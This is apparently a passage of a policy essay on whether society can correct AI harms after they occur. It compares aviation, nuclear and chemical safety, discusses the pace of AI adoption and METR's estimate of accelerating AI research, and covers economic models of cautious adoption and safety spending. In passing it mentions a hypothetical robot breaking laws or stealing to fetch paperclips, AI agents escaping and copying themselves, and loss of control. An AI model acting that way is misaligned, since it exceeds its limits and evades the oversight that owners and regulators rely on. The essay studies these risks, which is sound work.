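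The accord is stronger than Responsible Care originally was, because it requires outside auditors. AI companies also have some of the same reasons to watch one another as nuclear operators do, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, and much of what an inspector would learn about a model could help a rival build a better one. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An embedded evaluator who found a lapse as serious as nuclear operators sleeping in the control room could tell the company's board, and perhaps the public, but no federal regulator could shut the model down by suspending its licence.

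## Is there time to correct mistakes after they happen?

American nuclear operators began to inspect one another only after Three Mile Island, and chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal. Legislatures often wait for a disaster too. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Anyone who expects capitalism to adapt to AI, through markets or through reform, is mostly expecting people to fix problems after something goes wrong.

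People learn best from failures that are small, visible, repeated and survivable. They can learn from a small failure without suffering more harm than they can bear. They have to see the failure and trace it to a cause to know what to fix. One accident may be bad luck, so it usually takes several to show which precautions work. Enough people and institutions also have to survive to make the changes. Bad legal advice from a chatbot meets all these conditions, but a pandemic started with an AI model's help would meet hardly any of them, since even its cause might be hard to trace.

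### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation meets the conditions unusually well. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated how likely passengers around the world were to die each time they boarded a plane:

| Years | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
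| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved each decade, and it fell by about two-thirds in the decade to 2017. Passenger numbers grew about tenfold over the whole period, but the risk fell almost fortyfold, so fewer people died in total.

A plane crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, it gets wide news coverage, and flight recorders usually show investigators what happened. Airlines operate tens of thousands of flights a day, so recurring problems show up. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash still applies to the planes flying ten years later.

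The industry also learned from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The government then set up a system for pilots to report near misses confidentially, which NASA has run since 1976. United gained nothing by keeping its warning to itself, but it took a public body to make sure every airline got such warnings.

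Even in aviation, correction can come too late. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators estimated that the problem could cause about 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346. The regulators then grounded the model for 20 months, and travellers used other planes.

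### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will also give people time to learn. Researchers may improve AI very quickly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. They think most of the benefits and dangers come from using AI rather than developing it, so the speed of research matters much less than the speed of adoption.

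Their main historical example is electricity. Productivity hardly improved for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff to benefit from electric motors. Danger slows adoption further. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing.

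Slow adoption should also expose a dangerous system before it controls anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and nobody would put a similar system in charge of a factory. They also expect regulators to catch up with new uses of AI. After automated trading contributed to a brief crash in American share prices in 2010, for example, regulators introduced rules to pause trading when prices fall too fast.

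Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as markets. They say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, including in mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and that they ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of being careless. Their recent success story is self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. They think safety helped to cause these results, but they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulators contributed to the outcome too.

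Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of correction failing. People can usually tell which company made a car that hit somebody, but researchers still disagree about how much an app's recommendations contribute to teenagers' unhappiness. Competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

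Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to a similar comparison that trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a computer was expensive, and that many people who try AI use it for only a few hours. This is a good reply, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes isn't trusting it with anything important.

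They also describe three ways their argument could fail. Companies might adopt AI for consequential tasks too fast for regulators to act in time. A company might be so large that its failure would "take down civilization with it", so its bankruptcy would come too late to matter. Or an AI agent might escape and copy itself, though they consider this kind of catastrophe speculative. They propose making society more resilient to shocks from any source, for example by strengthening computer security and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

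### How the argument has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. At a conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. He still thought no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

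In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani started a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They want early warning of AI self-improvement, as they explain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. In their early tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

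A critic's essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. Unlike electricity, AI might be able to help design better versions of itself. If it can, fast adoption may matter most in the AI industry. Hospitals and banks could take twenty years to reorganise around AI while its developers did so in one.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

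The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

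According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

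Other evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this could speed up progress for a while without AI doing any of the research.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Better AI comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour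 and experiments are equally important, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that AI has sped up research labour four- to ninefold, or about tenfold after allowing for the easiest ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

These figures are compatible with the rejected papers. An engineer who chooses the questions can work much faster with an AI that writes code and runs experiments, even if the AI can't choose good questions. The two findings differ more in what they imply about next year. The need for humans to choose good questions may eventually limit the acceleration, but progress could become much faster if AI learns to do that too.

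### Why laws may arrive late

In June 2026, before METR's assessment, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments were already moving too slowly. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time. He worried that the early policy responses were "at least a year out of step" with AI. If a law takes three years and AI improves at twice its earlier pace throughout, companies will make six years' worth of progress before the law takes effect. At the bottom of METR's range, the figure would be about 3.3 years' worth.

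Acting earlier has its own problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can take up most of a company's effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than Congress can rewrite a law, so at first, while the risks were less clear, he favoured laws that only required transparency.

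He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration for frontier AI. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Such testing would catch some mistakes before they hurt anyone, but aviation's tests are good partly because investigators have studied thousands of accidents. AI testers would have to decide which tests predict a catastrophe before one has happened. And blocking a release wouldn't stop a company from using the model for its own research.

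### When the damage can't be undone

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman explain in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) why irreversible harm is a reason to adopt a technology gradually. To take a simplified example, suppose an industry could save $10 billion a year by switching to a new AI system. There is a 10 percent chance that the system has a serious flaw that would cause harm and wipe out the savings. A year of small trials would reveal the flaw.

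If the industry switches now, it can expect to save $9 billion this year, but there is a 10% chance of a flaw. If it could switch back as soon as it found the flaw, after $50 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion, so switching now would be worthwhile. If it couldn't switch back and the damage would reach $500 billion, the expected damage would be $50 billion, so it should wait. But if the companies had to pay for only a tenth of that damage, they would expect to lose $5 billion and would switch immediately.

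In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster might reveal that a technology is dangerous, and every year without one makes people more confident that it is safe. Suppose they initially see a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster once every five years on average. After ten years without one, their estimate should fall to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Private firms adopt too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. A tax on every use of the technology would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because the possible damage differs between industries.

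They also find that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, each improvement raises what people could lose as well as what they could gain. An acceleration like the one METR estimated could therefore strengthen the case for caution.

AI fits this model imperfectly. In the model's main version, people learn about the danger by waiting, but they find many of AI's faults only by using it. That favours early use where mistakes are easy to reverse. A period without disasters is also less reassuring if the technology keeps changing, because ten years without a disaster from weak AI systems is little evidence of what a much stronger one might do.

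### What it would be worth spending in advance

If people can't risk learning from a catastrophe, they have to pay to prevent it before they know whether it would have happened. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much they should spend. He starts with covid, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

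Jones also uses the value Americans appear to place on their own safety, about $10 million for each death prevented. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly U.S. output per person. Spread over twenty years, this could justify spending about 5 percent of output a year, if the spending worked well enough. In most versions of his full model, spending at least 1 percent of output a year is worthwhile, even if the model places no value on future generations.

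One percent of American output is roughly $300 billion a year, so spending that much for ten years would cost about $3 trillion. Reducing every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent about 340,000 deaths on average, worth $3.4 trillion at Jones's rate. So the programme would pay for itself if it reduced a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent. Nobody knows whether it would, and there may not be enough good researchers to use the money. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.01 percent would find the programme far too expensive.

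Actual spending seems to be much lower, though AI companies don't publish comparable figures. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. In 2023 the British government gave its new AI safety taskforce £100 million. A hundredfold increase in worldwide spending since 2020 would bring it to $5 billion, which is about a sixtieth of Jones's 1 percent for the United States alone and less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably spend on capital projects in 2026.

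Much of the cost of prevention might be lost output rather than direct spending, like the 4 percent that Americans gave up during covid. Pacing AI development would also mean giving up some growth.

### Signs that correction is or isn't keeping up

Narayanan and Kapoor have named two kinds of evidence that would count against their view that society has decades to adapt to AI. In 2025 they called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key measure, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In 2026 they added AI agents' ability to do open-ended research. If experts began to accept the agents' papers, and hospitals or power companies handed important decisions to AI within months, their view would be hard to defend.

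Those who fear that correction will fail pay more attention to the speed of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full self-improvement would arrive in less than a year if the trend continued, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. So he should be reassured if METR repeated its study in 2027 and found that progress had slowed again, or that researchers' extra speed no longer produced better models.

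Both sides could also learn from what happens after accidents. The attack on Hugging Face was visible and survivable, so it could be the kind of warning that made flying safer. Correction is keeping up if developers find the cause, share it, and stop later models from doing the same thing, but it is falling behind if new models come out faster than fixes. For example, if a fix takes six months and a company releases a model every two months, three more models may have the same fault. An open-weight model can also stay in use after its developer finds the problem, whereas a faulty aircraft can be grounded.

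Anthropic has had difficulty telling in time whether its own warning threshold has been met. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which applies whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The four months between mid-July and the announcement would be a very fast response time for a legislature, but at the pace METR estimated, they were long enough for about eight months of progress at the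 old rate.
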